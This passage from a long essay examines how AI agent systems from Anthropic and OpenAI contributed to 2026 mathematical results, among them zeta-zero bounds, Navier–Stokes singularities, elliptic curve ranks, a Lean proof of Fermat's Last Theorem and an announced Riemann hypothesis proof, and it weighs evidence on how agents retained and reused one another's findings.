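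Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* is a history of the second run that Claude later wrote from the logs. The first run had left a file of 106 ideas that had survived its tests, each with a note on what it had established. The coordinator, the instance of Claude that talked to Sumner and wrote the subagents' instructions, read the notes before it launched anything. It decided that none was a partial proof, because each one restated a known theorem, was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, checked a finite number of cases or was nearly a tautology. From then on it used the file only as a list of things for subagents not to repeat. When Claude wrote the history, it found nothing in the eventual proof that came from the file.

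The second run therefore had access to the first run's findings but got little from them, though the failures did influence how it tested ideas. All 106 attempts had failed in much the same way, and the coordinator had subagents work out why. They collected functions and number systems that resemble the real ones but for which the Riemann hypothesis is false. A supposed proof that works equally well for one of these must contain a mistake, so the coordinator told most later subagents to check for this.

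The notes may also have had a less visible influence. Several of the 106 described the Weil form through the signs of a finite matrix, as the successful argument does, but Claude could not tell from the logs whether the coordinator got the idea from them. Repeating the second run without the file would be the removal test for retention, although one repeat of such a long search would prove little either way.

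### From a failed construction to two thirds

Each subagent worked in its own session and could read only its instructions and the files they named. It could not see the coordinator's conversation with Sumner or the other subagents' work, so its findings could reach the next subagent only through an external record.

Almost everything the coordinator tried on the first day failed. One subagent, labelled R4, tried to build an object that would force the Weil form to be positive, which would prove the hypothesis. Instead, it reported that an operator it had built from the primes had dozens to hundreds of negative directions. The coordinator passed this on to Sumner, then did nothing with it for twelve hours.

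When Sumner asked for more ideas that evening, the coordinator proposed seven, which it said came from "specific things tonight's agents found" (Anthropic, *How the one-half result was found*, annotated transcript, 2026). One was to use R4's obstacle as a tool. If every pair of zeros off the line produces a negative direction, then a limit on the number of negative directions also limits the number of zeros off the line. The coordinator gave this idea and R4's files to a new subagent, E2.

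After about fifty minutes, E2 argued that the plan could not work. R4 had used the wrong operator, and the right one has no negative directions in any range that a computer can check. An hour and a half later, E2 reversed the plan by counting positive directions instead, as in the example with 100 zeros, and arrived at one half. This resembles the work of Tao's two mathematicians, except that here one model filled every role.

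Sumner next asked for two thirds. The subagent that took this on, E2-pairs, read E2's proof and the reports of subagents that had tried to refute it. Its instructions included a good diagnosis of what was missing. Montgomery's argument relies on the inequality *m*² ≥ 2*m* − 1 for whole numbers, and E2 had replaced his whole numbers with eigenvalues, which measure how strongly positive or negative each direction is. The inequality holds for eigenvalues too, because it is equivalent to (*m* − 1)² ≥ 0. The coordinator had dismissed that version as too weak and recommended another approach, but E2-pairs ran numerical experiments whose results contradicted its instructions. It then used a matrix inequality of von Neumann's to separate the contribution of zeros on the line from that of the pairs off it, which made Montgomery's inequality strong enough.

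An infrastructure error stopped E2-pairs four minutes after it saved this proof to disk. The coordinator found the file, checked the proof and restarted the subagent, which derived the bound of two thirds in eleven minutes. Another subagent had worked out a better choice of functions, which added about half a percentage point to the bound.

The record is limited because Claude wrote both the history and the annotations, and the published logs omit the model's private reasoning. But the instructions, files and messages are dated, and they show retention, useful partial progress and adaptation within the second run. E2-pairs started from a proof less than a day old, and both E2 and E2-pairs dropped the part of their instructions that turned out to be wrong and kept the rest.

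Attempts on the hypothesis by thirty of the sixty subagents contributed nothing to the result, and only two subagents supplied its main ideas. A sceptic could argue that Claude made many separate attempts and one happened to succeed. That explanation fits the first day of the run quite well, but not the step from one half to two thirds, which needed the earlier argument. Nobody has given sixty fresh subagents the same total effort without access to each other's reports, so the run does not establish reuse by the strict standard of a matched-budget comparison.

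Anthropic described Sumner's contribution as mostly encouragement. The paper, which names Claude as its author (Claude 2026), credits him with having "posed the problem and guided the investigation", and this description fits the logs better. He offered starting points for three approaches, all of which failed. He also asked for new directions while R4's finding lay unused, and he set the target of two thirds, although the coordinator had guessed three minutes earlier that he would. None of the mathematics in the proof came from him. Without him, the coordinator would quite possibly have left R4's finding unused, which would mean that Claude could produce a finding that made further progress possible but needed somebody to tell it to continue.

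Other subagents checked the result before any mathematician did. One of them found a false premise in E2's write-up and suggested a fix that went into the final proof. Anthropic mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman then studied the argument and derived it independently. Eric Easley, also at Anthropic, worked with Claude on a Lean version.

### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

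The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to the motion of fluids. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million, is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must always keep doing so. Viscosity tends to smooth out the motion, but the fluid might still develop a singularity, in which its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

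On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that singularities can form when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. In the proof, a vortex spirals inward and becomes longer and thinner as it speeds up, while its total energy remains finite. Several terms in the equations grow without limit, and the difficulty was making them cancel exactly enough to keep the force smooth.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the company's search, which started on 1 September after OpenAI researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They gave all the open ones, and some problems they considered easier, to groups of agents running on a new internal model. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups to prove that fluid motion stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of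 the internet and send messages within their group.

One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that a singularity can form even when no outside force acts on the fluid. The result surprised OpenAI's researchers, who decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising of the Millennium problems. They moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution into the agents' prompts.

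The researchers also passed findings between groups. They had encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pick out the most useful insights from each group, and wrote these into new prompts. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents running at once, received some of these prompts. It reached a solution about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

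The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens, roughly 4,000 times as many as Claude's two runs on the zeta function. OpenAI's executives said it cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The agents clearly retained their findings in this case, even when OpenAI moved them to a further trained version of the model partway through the search. The Euler solution is impressive in its own right, but it is harder to establish whether it was partial progress towards Navier–Stokes. OpenAI does not identify any step in the later proof that comes from the Euler solution, and describes no attempt in which the agents worked without that solution or without the insights from other groups. Ten thousand agents given only the problem might also have succeeded.

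People steered the Navier–Stokes search more than the zeta function search. In the zeta function search, Claude's coordinator read the subagents' reports, proposed the next directions and wrote the instructions, while Sumner prompted it to continue. At OpenAI, researchers chose the easier problems, recognized how the Euler result might be useful and decided when the groups should learn from one another. The Navier–Stokes agents sent each other 2.7 million messages, which may contain many cases of adaptation, but OpenAI's account of the search doesn't describe any such cases.

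### The dispute over where the ideas came from

Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, released several results he and Alpöge had obtained with the help of AI. One was that the Euler equations can develop a singularity when a smooth force acts on the fluid. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the pair built on a research programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

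Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress during the previous week and adopted their method to attack the full problem, Scientific American reported. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied that their work had influenced the company's proof. He said the model had solved the Euler problem by entirely different means, but acknowledged that its Navier–Stokes solution followed a method similar to theirs.

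The pair had also used Codex for their unpublished work. According to the summary of Buckmaster's statement in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026), he asked whether those private sessions had informed OpenAI's work. Buckmaster said he did not know. OpenAI stated that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

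OpenAI now says the rumour it heard on 1 September was related to Alpöge and Buckmaster. After finishing its own proof, it contacted them, believing they had also solved Navier–Stokes. It says it offered to release the results together and recognise their priority. Buckmaster described these talks differently and reported demands to remove Alpöge, who works for a competitor, from authorship. OpenAI has since recognised the pair's priority for the Euler equations with an outside force.

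The dispute matters here because OpenAI's account presents the agents' own Euler result as the starting point for their work on Navier–Stokes. If the Euler proof used entirely different methods from Alpöge and Buckmaster's, and the Navier–Stokes proof used similar ones, then part of the Navier–Stokes method probably came from something other than the Euler proof. One possible source is the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, since the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. In that case they were building on human work. The agents may also have found the method independently, as two groups working on the same problem sometimes do. If some trace of Alpöge and Buckmaster's sessions had reached the model through training, the model would have retained other people's partial progress in its weights, by the slow route that Tao described to Patel. Outsiders cannot tell from what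 has been published so far which of these explanations is correct.

A rumour can help even without mathematical details, because it suggests that a problem is within reach and worth an enormous budget. One commenter on Computational Complexity's post argued that choosing the right path is the hardest part of research, and that on Navier–Stokes people had already found a path for the agents to explore. Alpöge and Buckmaster continued along that path themselves. In November they announced that a singularity can form in the Navier–Stokes equations without any outside force, as Quanta Magazine reported.

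### The race for high-rank elliptic curves

Alpöge had also used Claude that August in a decades-old contest among number theorists. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *Ax* + *B*, and the interesting solutions are those where *x* and *y* are both whole numbers or fractions. Known solutions lead to new ones. For example, the curve *y*² = *x*³ − 2 contains the point (3, 5), because 25 = 27 − 2. The line that touches the curve at this point crosses it again at another solution, (129/100, 383/1000).

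On this curve, similar steps lead from (3, 5) to every other solution in fractions. The curve has rank 1 because one starting point is enough, while a curve of rank 31 needs 31 independent ones. Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily high. MathWorld's *Elliptic Curve Rank* cites a prediction that only finitely many curves have a rank above 21, which makes the recent records remarkable.

| When found | Rank at least | Credited to |
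|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 28 | Noam Elkies |
| 2024 | 29 | Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun |
| September 2025, announced August 2026 | 30 | Elkies and Klagsbrun |
| Submitted 20 August 2026 | 30 | Claude, Alpöge and Ava Howell |
| Submitted 23 August 2026 | 31 | Claude, Alpöge and Howell |
| Announced by 17 October 2026 | 32 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li |

The older rank records started from a known construction. *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I* (2026) describes a surface that contains a family of elliptic curves, one for each value of a parameter *t*. The construction provides 17 independent points on a typical curve in the family, and a searcher then looks for values of *t* that give more. According to the paper, every curve of rank above 24 found before the summer of 2026 came from this surface, as far as is known. Elkies used it for his 2006 record, so people had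 relied on the same surface for almost twenty years.

Bischoff reported in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Alpöge and Howell, a cryptographer, used a relatively simple prompt and an internal version of Claude. Both know the field well. The research group Epoch AI had included a curve of rank 30 in a collection of open problems for AI, hoping that a solution would come from "a useful new idea" (Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank*). Anybody can check the result by confirming that the listed points lie on the curve and are independent, but the points contain no information about how Claude found the curve. The three days between Claude's two records don't show whether the second search built on the first or the same search just kept running.

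The curves therefore provide no evidence of retention, reuse or adaptation. There is a modest case for useful partial progress, because Costa and Lozano-Robledo (2026), in *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions*, started from Claude's curve of rank 31 and constructed larger number systems in which its rank is higher. But a single curve of rank 31 does little to help a searcher find one of rank 32, because that requires a better method or a better family of curves.

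Quanta Magazine headlined its November report on the contest "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits". The dates alone suggest some limit. Claude went from rank 30 to 31 in three days, but Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li were the first to reach 32, and theHigherGeometer (2026) posted their curve on Mastodon eight weeks after Claude's last record. Costa and Lozano-Robledo credit Claude with helping to find the earlier curve but mention no AI for the rank 32 curve. If Claude had found a method that could be repeated to keep raising the rank, it would probably have reached 32 first, unless Alpöge and Howell had stopped looking.

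## The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Almost every step in a long formal proof depends on others proved earlier, unlike in a search for elliptic curves. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and had to keep using one another's results for eleven days.

Pierre de Fermat claimed around 1637 that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. A reviewer found a gap, and Wiles spent a year repairing it, in the end with his former student Richard Taylor. By 2026 hardly any number theorist doubted the result. The agents therefore had to translate a known proof into Lean, including the steps that mathematicians skip and decades of earlier theory that nobody had yet translated. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has a five-year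 grant of £1 million to do part of the same work.

The run started on 7 August and finished on the evening of the 17th. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline with excerpts from the agents' reasoning, counts 29,511 theorems in the finished proof, about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside the proof files and about 13 million lines of code. That is over five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean. The archive for the Riemann hypothesis later reached 17 million lines. The agents produced about six billion output tokens, roughly a twentieth of what OpenAI's agents produced on Navier–Stokes. People wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, which states the theorem. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher behind the project, occasionally told the agents what to prioritise.

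### From a counterexample to a contradiction

The agents followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor's 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument. If *a*ᵖ + *b*ᵖ = *c*ᵖ for some prime *p*, then the equation *y*² = *x*(*x* − *a*ᵖ)(*x* + *b*ᵖ) defines an elliptic curve known as a Frey curve. The proof shows that no such curve can exist.

The proof has three stages. They use the curve's mod *p* representation, which records the symmetries of the points on the curve that give zero when *p* copies of the point are added together. First, Barry Mazur's work implies that this representation is irreducible, meaning that it has no smaller representation inside it. Second, Wiles and Taylor's argument shows that the curve is modular, so the number of solutions its equation has modulo each prime (with a few exceptions) matches a coefficient of a modular form, a highly symmetric function. Third, Kenneth Ribet's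 theorem turns this modular form into another one at "level 2", but no such form exists at that level.

### How Prove2Me works

The agents used Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University had designed for people and AI agents to write Lean proofs together. The main design decision, according to *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), was to separate the statement of a theorem from its proof.

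An agent first posts a statement in Lean, with a description in ordinary language that other agents can search. The statement becomes a node, which Anthropic calls a card, in a shared graph. Nobody can edit a card, so correcting a mistake requires a new one. In the Fermat run, other agents usually checked that a new statement was true as written before anyone tried to prove it. An agent then submits a proof, which may rely on other cards, including ones that nobody has proved yet. On the platform, such a proof is called a proof-sketch. Lean checks that the statement follows from those cards, and once agents have proved all of them, the platform automatically marks the statement as proved.

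Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the Sensitivity Conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019. If one chooses more than half of the corners of an *n*-dimensional cube, some chosen corner must have at least √*n* chosen neighbours. On a square, for example, any three corners include one that is next to both of the others. The proof-sketch relies on three main lemmas:

- A certain matrix that describes the cube has 2ⁿ eigenvalues, and half of them equal √*n*.
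- Removing a row and the matching column can destroy at most one of these large eigenvalues, so removing fewer than half of them leaves a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is at least √*n*.
- The largest eigenvalue of the remaining matrix is no greater than the largest number of chosen neighbours that any chosen corner has.

The three lemmas together imply the result, and Lean can check this before any of them is proved. Different agents can then prove the lemmas without compiling the main theorem or communicating with each other.

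Tao had told Patel that nothing comparable to Lean exists for strategies, and a proof-sketch partly fills that gap. It can show that a lemma would be enough to prove the theorem before anyone knows how to prove the lemma, but it can't show that the lemma is any easier than the theorem. An agent could post a sketch whose lemma restates the original problem in slightly different words, as DeepMind's agent did in its failed attempts on Erdős problems, and Lean would accept it.

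### Mazur's theorem, from statement to use

In the branch of the graph that dealt with Mazur's work, for example, an agent reviewed the statements for one special case, points of order 19, early on day 2. One statement listed the rational solutions of *y*² + *y* = *x*³ + *x*² − 9*x* − 15. The agent checked that (5, 9) and (5, −10) are solutions, since both sides equal 90, and cited published work showing that the only other rational solution is the point at infinity. Agents proved this case the same day.

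On the morning of day 5, the agents' shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the branch. One agent was stuck on a step about line bundles, which attach a line to every point of a space, in this case two curves glued together at finitely many points. The agent gave up on its first approach and recalled John Milnor's theorem about how to build a line bundle on the whole space from a line bundle on each curve and a rule for matching them at the joins. This reduced the problem to a list of nonzero numbers, one for each join, and agreed with an algebraic description the agent already had. In the afternoon the agents cut the estimate to between a few days and a week. They finished the branch at about 9:40 that evening.

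The agents had been waiting for a theorem they called N1, Mazur's result that a certain object built from a modular curve has only finitely many points with rational coordinates. Three agents noticed within half a minute of one another that the platform had marked it proved. The proof of irreducibility used N1 in an argument by contradiction. If the Frey curve's mod *p* representation were reducible, then N1 and another card would force an element called the cuspidal class to be zero, but a third card is a proof that it isn't. The order of the cuspidal class is the numerator of (*p* − 1)/12 in lowest terms, which is 4 when *p* = 17. When *p* = 13 the numerator is 1, so the class is zero and there is no contradiction. Some small primes therefore need a different proof, and Buzzard points out on his blog, Xena (*FLT*, 2026), that an earlier Lean proof by people covers them.

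Five hours later, after a remark from a human reviewer, an agent read through the finished branch to find out which of Mazur's arguments the team had used. It concluded that the proof followed his 1977 paper on torsion points, not the 1978 paper that people usually cite for Frey curves. The graph therefore contained a complete argument that at least one of the agents working on it had to reconstruct by reading. The other parts of the proof took almost six more days. An agent proved the last open statement on the evening of day 11, and within seconds the platform marked Ribet's theorem, the modularity theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem as proved.

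Prove2Me checks each card separately, so these marks did not yet establish a complete proof. The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform, and a day later it built them as a single Lean project. Two independent checking programs also accepted the result, and Buzzard compiled the code and ran one of the checkers himself.

### The attempts that failed

Claude's earlier attempts at the theorem had failed. Anthropic wrote in its announcement of the proof that, after some early success, the agents "quickly lost track of the project's state" and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia laboratory that built Prove2Me, adds that they duplicated work, which Anthropic's announcement does not mention. Anthropic reports that the failed attempts supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting boilerplate, which comes to roughly 700,000 lines.

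The effort succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me. Anthropic credits the graph, which the agents used to decide what to try next, as well as faster compilation and search for existing results. There is no sign that anyone retrained the model during the run, so what the agents accumulated was apparently in the graph and its attached files. An agent that started on day 11 could use a theorem from day 1 by relying on its card, without knowing who had proved it or how. This counts as retention under the removal test, whether or not it is called learning, because without the card the later agent would have had to prove the theorem again.

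Agents still had to choose the next step. They wrote the statements, decided how to divide a theorem into smaller ones, and revised those decisions. On day 7 they changed the graph so that the final theorem depended on a different set of cards, and the number of proved theorems under it briefly fell. In OpenAI's search on Navier–Stokes, researchers decided which findings to pass between groups and when. In the Fermat project, the agents mostly made these decisions themselves, within a system that people had designed.

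Before-and-after evidence of this kind is weaker than a matched-budget comparison. Anthropic does not report whether the failed attempts used the same model or how much computing they had, so some of the improvement could have come from a stronger model or a longer run. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their own case studies. Six agents on Prove2Me wrote 151,000 lines of Lean for a textbook on bandit algorithms, while an earlier project without the platform used 30,000 agents to write 130,000 lines for a textbook on combinatorics. But the six agents also ran on newer models, and Chen and colleagues leave a comparison that varies only the platform to future work.

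One entry from day 10 is better evidence of reuse. A second agent had given Claude a step in the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, another ingredient of Wiles's proof, and estimated that it would take "weeks". Claude finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes, explaining that a proof it had written on Friday "already contained the hard representation theory in disguise". The platform accepted the new 7,300-line proof on the first try, and four minutes later another agent's card that depended on it closed. Claude had recognised that the argument behind one result would also work for another, which is more than citing an earlier theorem. However, the explanation is Claude's own, and nobody gave the step to an agent without the earlier proof for comparison.

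### Corrections between agents

On day 3, an agent was planning a proof about functions that have expansions as series in a variable *q*. It had claimed that the coefficients of every series in a certain family have bounded denominators, so that multiplying by some fixed whole number would clear all the fractions. Another agent pointed out that this was wrong. The first agent worked through the example 1/(*pj* + 1), where *j* is a standard function whose series begins with 1/*q*. If one keeps only that first term and takes *p* = 5, the result is

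*q*/5 − *q*²/25 + *q*³/125 − …

and no whole number clears all of those denominators. The agent dropped its planned proof, but noted that the statement it had been trying to prove might still be true.

A similar exchange took place about an hour and a half before the end of the run. An agent had approved a lemma because it assumed that two maps must be equal if multiplying each by *r* gives the same map. The lemma failed for much the same reason that doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2 on a twelve-hour clock. After another agent objected, the first one rechecked its argument, admitted its mistake and decided to post a correction. It kept a second claim from its review, which the objection did not affect.

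Both agents changed only what the objection affected, which is the fourth sign, adaptation. But Claude chose most of the excerpts, and Anthropic has not verified the mathematics in them. In every excerpt, an agent that receives an objection ends up agreeing with it, so we can't tell whether it would have rejected a mistaken one. An excerpt from day 8 gives some reason to doubt that it would. An agent that could not remember whether a certain number was 1 or 2 wrote "let me just trust" another agent's answer of 2, although it then found a reason why that was correct.

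None of these mistakes could have led to a false theorem, because Lean would have rejected any attempt to prove the lemmas. Checking the statements mainly saved effort. Lean will accept a proof sketch that relies on a false statement, and agents could then spend days on other parts of a branch that can never be proved. On day 9, the agents found a false statement at about 10 a.m., corrected it, and had proved the whole branch that depended on it before 1 p.m.

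### A route that people had already found

Buzzard wrote on Xena that the run tells us "essentially nothing" mathematically. As far as he could see, the proof faithfully follows the early literature and adds nothing to it. Wiles, Taylor, Mazur and Ribet had already found the key ideas. The agents also took their opening steps from the plan of Buzzard's project and adapted 106 files of human-written code from that project and the earlier Lean proof for small exponents.

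This helps explain why the agents used 29,511 of the roughly 30,300 theorems they proved, or 97%, whereas half of the subagents in the zeta function search contributed nothing to its result. People who follow a published proof know roughly which lemmas they will need. The agents still had to find thousands of intermediate statements that the literature leaves out, and new routes when some of the planned ones failed, as with the line bundles. These statements count as useful partial progress because other agents later used them, but such progress is much easier to make than progress on the problem that Tao's two collaborators face, where nobody knows whether any approach will work.

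Buzzard was nevertheless excited by what the run implies about translating mathematics into Lean. He expects that if a team of agents can work through thousands of pages of literature in eleven days, machines will start checking new research as it appears and find gaps in older work. He is less sure than most of his colleagues that the published literature is sound.

### Reuse and duplication

The finished proof has about eighteen local lemmas for every theorem on the platform. An agent can rely on another agent's card, but the lemmas inside a proof file are private to that file. An agent that needs a small fact nobody has posted as a card has to prove it in its own file or copy it from another.

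About two weeks after the run, somebody asked Claude what would keep the proof out of Mathlib, and Anthropic published parts of Claude's answer. According to Claude, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement in another proof file word for word. About a fifth of the lines in these files are exact copies of lines elsewhere in the proof, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. If the two-in-five figure holds for the local lemmas alone, roughly 320,000 of them are distinct.

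The repeated statements don't all represent repeated work. Some agents may have copied a lemma with its proof, which reuses the earlier result but makes the code harder to maintain, while others may have proved the lemma again without using the earlier result. Claude's figures don't separate these cases, and they miss equivalent lemmas that are worded differently, so agents may have duplicated more or less work than the figures suggest.

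Some duplication comes from how Prove2Me works. It uses separate, fixed cards so that many agents can work at once without having to merge edits to shared files, where changing one theorem can force Lean to recompile everything that depends on it. But the cards also make small results harder to find. Sebastian Ullrich (2026), a Lean 4 developer, suggested that the code probably looks so different from Mathlib because the platform gives each theorem its own file and stores the proof separately.

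| | Fermat proof | Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 60,475 | 8,312 |
| Median length of a file | 63 lines | 186 lines |
| Files over 1,500 lines | More than 900 | 2 |

The code takes nearly twenty times as long as Mathlib to compile, even on a machine with 96 processor cores. It also breaks easily. When the team moved it to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs. Its file lengths and missing documentation alone would disqualify it from Mathlib. The published version has no comments because the agents had mixed mathematical remarks with bookkeeping, and Anthropic removed both.

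A deeper obstacle is that many of the theorems are narrower than their names suggest. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of the code with the papers behind it, and found no mathematical errors but many differences in scope. For example, Darmon, Diamond and Taylor define a modular elliptic curve geometrically, such as by a map from a modular curve. The Lean version only requires a modular form whose coefficients match the curve's at suitable primes. This is enough for Fermat's Last Theorem, but anyone who needs the map would have to prove that the two definitions agree, and Asher did not find such a proof in the code. In its answer, Claude likewise described the results credited to Mazur, Ribet and Wiles as restricted versions, whereas theorems in Mathlib are meant to be general enough to state only once.

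Buzzard had considered this trade-off months before the run, in a February discussion among Lean users, *sloplib* (Buzzard, 2026). He imagined AI tools developing a theory he needed, such as that of the Tate curve, in badly written Lean with proofs ten times too long, and asked what exactly would be wrong with that. The Fermat proof includes such a development of Tate curves. After reviewing the proof, he told Anthropic that AI-written Lean was now "robust enough to be built upon", and pointed to the proof's many layers. His own project continues because he still has to add general theorems to Mathlib and write a guide to the modern proof that people can explore.

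## How Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced in a four-page statement on his website that he and an unreleased version of Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859. Unlike the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, they had no published proof to follow. Alpöge published no logs like those from the August search for a bound on the zeros, but his statement includes a dated list of steps that outlines the discovery.

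### What the hypothesis states

Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and a smooth formula predicts quite accurately how many lie below any number *x*. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to the error in this prediction, and the wave from a zero with real part *b* grows like *xᵇ*. According to the hypothesis, *b* is 1/2 for every relevant zero, so each wave grows only like the square root of *x*. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Maier (2026) calls this the best possible control over the count of primes.

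There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula overestimates the count by about 38,000. Apart from some slowly growing factors, the hypothesis limits the error to about a million. The quasi-Riemann theorem from OpenAI's October release limits it only to about 32 billion, which is nearly as large as the count itself.

Pagel (2026) points out in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that almost nobody doubted the hypothesis, because computers had already confirmed it for the first 12 trillion zeros of the zeta function. Alpöge and Claude proved a more general version that also covers the Dirichlet *L*-functions. The zeta function helps describe how all primes are distributed, and the *L*-functions do the same for primes that leave a particular remainder when divided by a given number, such as the primes that end in 7.

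### Two ideas from a simpler setting

Mathematicians had long ago proved versions of the Riemann hypothesis in simpler settings. For example, one can look for solutions to the equation of the curve *y*² = *x*³ − 2 among the remainders on division by 7. Of the 49 possible pairs, six work, with *x* equal to 3, 5 or 6 and *y* equal to 2 or 5. Helmut Hasse proved in the 1930s that for nearly every prime *p*, the number of solutions among the remainders on division by *p* differs from *p* by at most 2√*p*, which is about 5.3 when *p* is 7. The curve has its own zeta function, and Hasse's bound is equivalent to a Riemann hypothesis for that function. André Weil extended the result to all curves in the 1940s, and Pierre Deligne extended it to higher dimensions in the 1970s.

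In 1969, Sergei Stepanov introduced a method for proving such results, and Alpöge wanted to extend it to the ordinary primes. The method starts with a polynomial that equals zero at every solution being counted. If the polynomial has degree 1,000, it has at most 1,000 zeros, so there can be at most 1,000 solutions. The limit is lower if each solution is a repeated zero, as 3 is for (*x* − 3)². If every solution is a zero of multiplicity ten, meaning that it counts as ten zeros, there can be at most 100 solutions.

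A polynomial and its derivative both equal zero at a double zero, so you can check for multiplicity by taking derivatives. But whole numbers have no obvious derivative, which Alpöge gives as the reason multiplicity is hard to find when working with ordinary primes.

OpenAI's release of 6 October contained what Alpöge calls "the Siegel argument", presumably because it rules out Siegel zeros. Another result in the release was stronger, but Alpöge immediately recognised this argument as Stepanov's method without multiplicity. He did not yet see that it would lead to the full hypothesis. His list of steps begins on 6 October with a "Stepanov determinant", which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, identifies as OpenAI's result. On 20 October, Tao's *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026) invited people to use AI to explore arguments against Siegel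 zeros.

The second idea was a new proof of Weil's and Deligne's theorems that relies on signs. Alpöge summarises it as *qN* = *Mᵏ* + *R*, where *q* is the size of the number system, like the 7 in the example, and *M* is the error to be limited. The equation comes from calculating one total in two ways. Geometry shows that *N* and *Mᵏ* have opposite signs, so the remainder *R* must be at least as large as *Mᵏ*. A limit on *R* therefore also limits *M*. The limit on *R* can be loose, because taking the *k*th root removes most of the excess. If it is 1,000 times too large, the limit on *M* is about twice too large when *k* = 10 and only 7% too large when *k* = 100.

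Alpöge wrote that he had been steering the work towards combining "two quite different ideas present in a toy setting", which seem to be these two. He described the sign argument as something he "had", but did not say how much of it came from Claude.

### A chain of theta lifts

Alpöge and Claude next had to find a setting with the ordinary primes where both ideas would still work. Alpöge says he guided the pair to the right one, the theory of automorphic forms. These forms are a large family that includes the modular forms in Wiles's proof. A theta lift turns an automorphic form with one group of symmetries into a form with a different group.

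Alpöge and Claude found that they could obtain multiplicity two in this setting, the equivalent of a double zero, and that more theta lifts would give higher multiplicities. After that, Alpöge was sure they would succeed. But the argument now required automorphic forms on larger groups, a subject he had never mastered and felt uncomfortable working in.

Claude then proposed a chain of about √*X* lifts to handle a sum over primes up to *X*, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand lifts. Alpöge chose this from dozens of surprising suggestions as the one most likely to astonish other mathematicians, then asked what else the length could have been.

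Stepanov's original method explains that question. Up to constants, a multiplicity of *m* gives an error of about *q*/*m* + *m*. When *q* is 10,000, a multiplicity of 10 gives an error of about 1,010, while one of 100 gives about 200. The method breaks down at much higher multiplicities, so the best choice is about √*q*. If each lift adds one unit of multiplicity and *X* replaces *q*, the natural length is √*X*. Claude's suggestion therefore followed the analogy Alpöge had set up, but it meant accepting a construction that gets longer without limit as *X* grows.

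According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated guide to the code, the finished proof contains chains of about this length. They help limit how far a certain sum over primes can rise above its predicted value. An upper limit alone is enough to rule out zeros to the right of the centre line, and symmetry then rules out zeros to the left. According to Alpöge's list, he and Claude settled on this sum on 20 October, so at least one dated intermediate step became part of the final argument.

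| Date in 2026 | Step | Who contributed it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Stepanov's method without multiplicity | OpenAI published the argument, and Alpöge recognised the connection to Stepanov |
| 9 October | A kind of derivative on certain elliptic curves, with values divisible by high powers of some primes | Unclear |
| From 19 October | A search for an automorphic version of the sign argument | Alpöge set the direction |
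| 20 October | The switch to a particular sum over primes | Unclear |
| By 16 November | Multiplicity two, and more from further theta lifts | Alpöge and Claude together |
| By 16 November | A chain of about √*X* lifts | Claude |
| 16 November | The generalised Riemann hypothesis | Mostly Claude, with Alpöge struggling to keep up |

The statement is not a neutral record. Claude compiled the list of dates by searching the earlier work, and Alpöge warned that where Claude was the expert, he was paraphrasing its summaries, which might make no sense. He may also have been too generous to Claude. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) read the statement partly as "a paean to Claude".

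### Whether this was a climb

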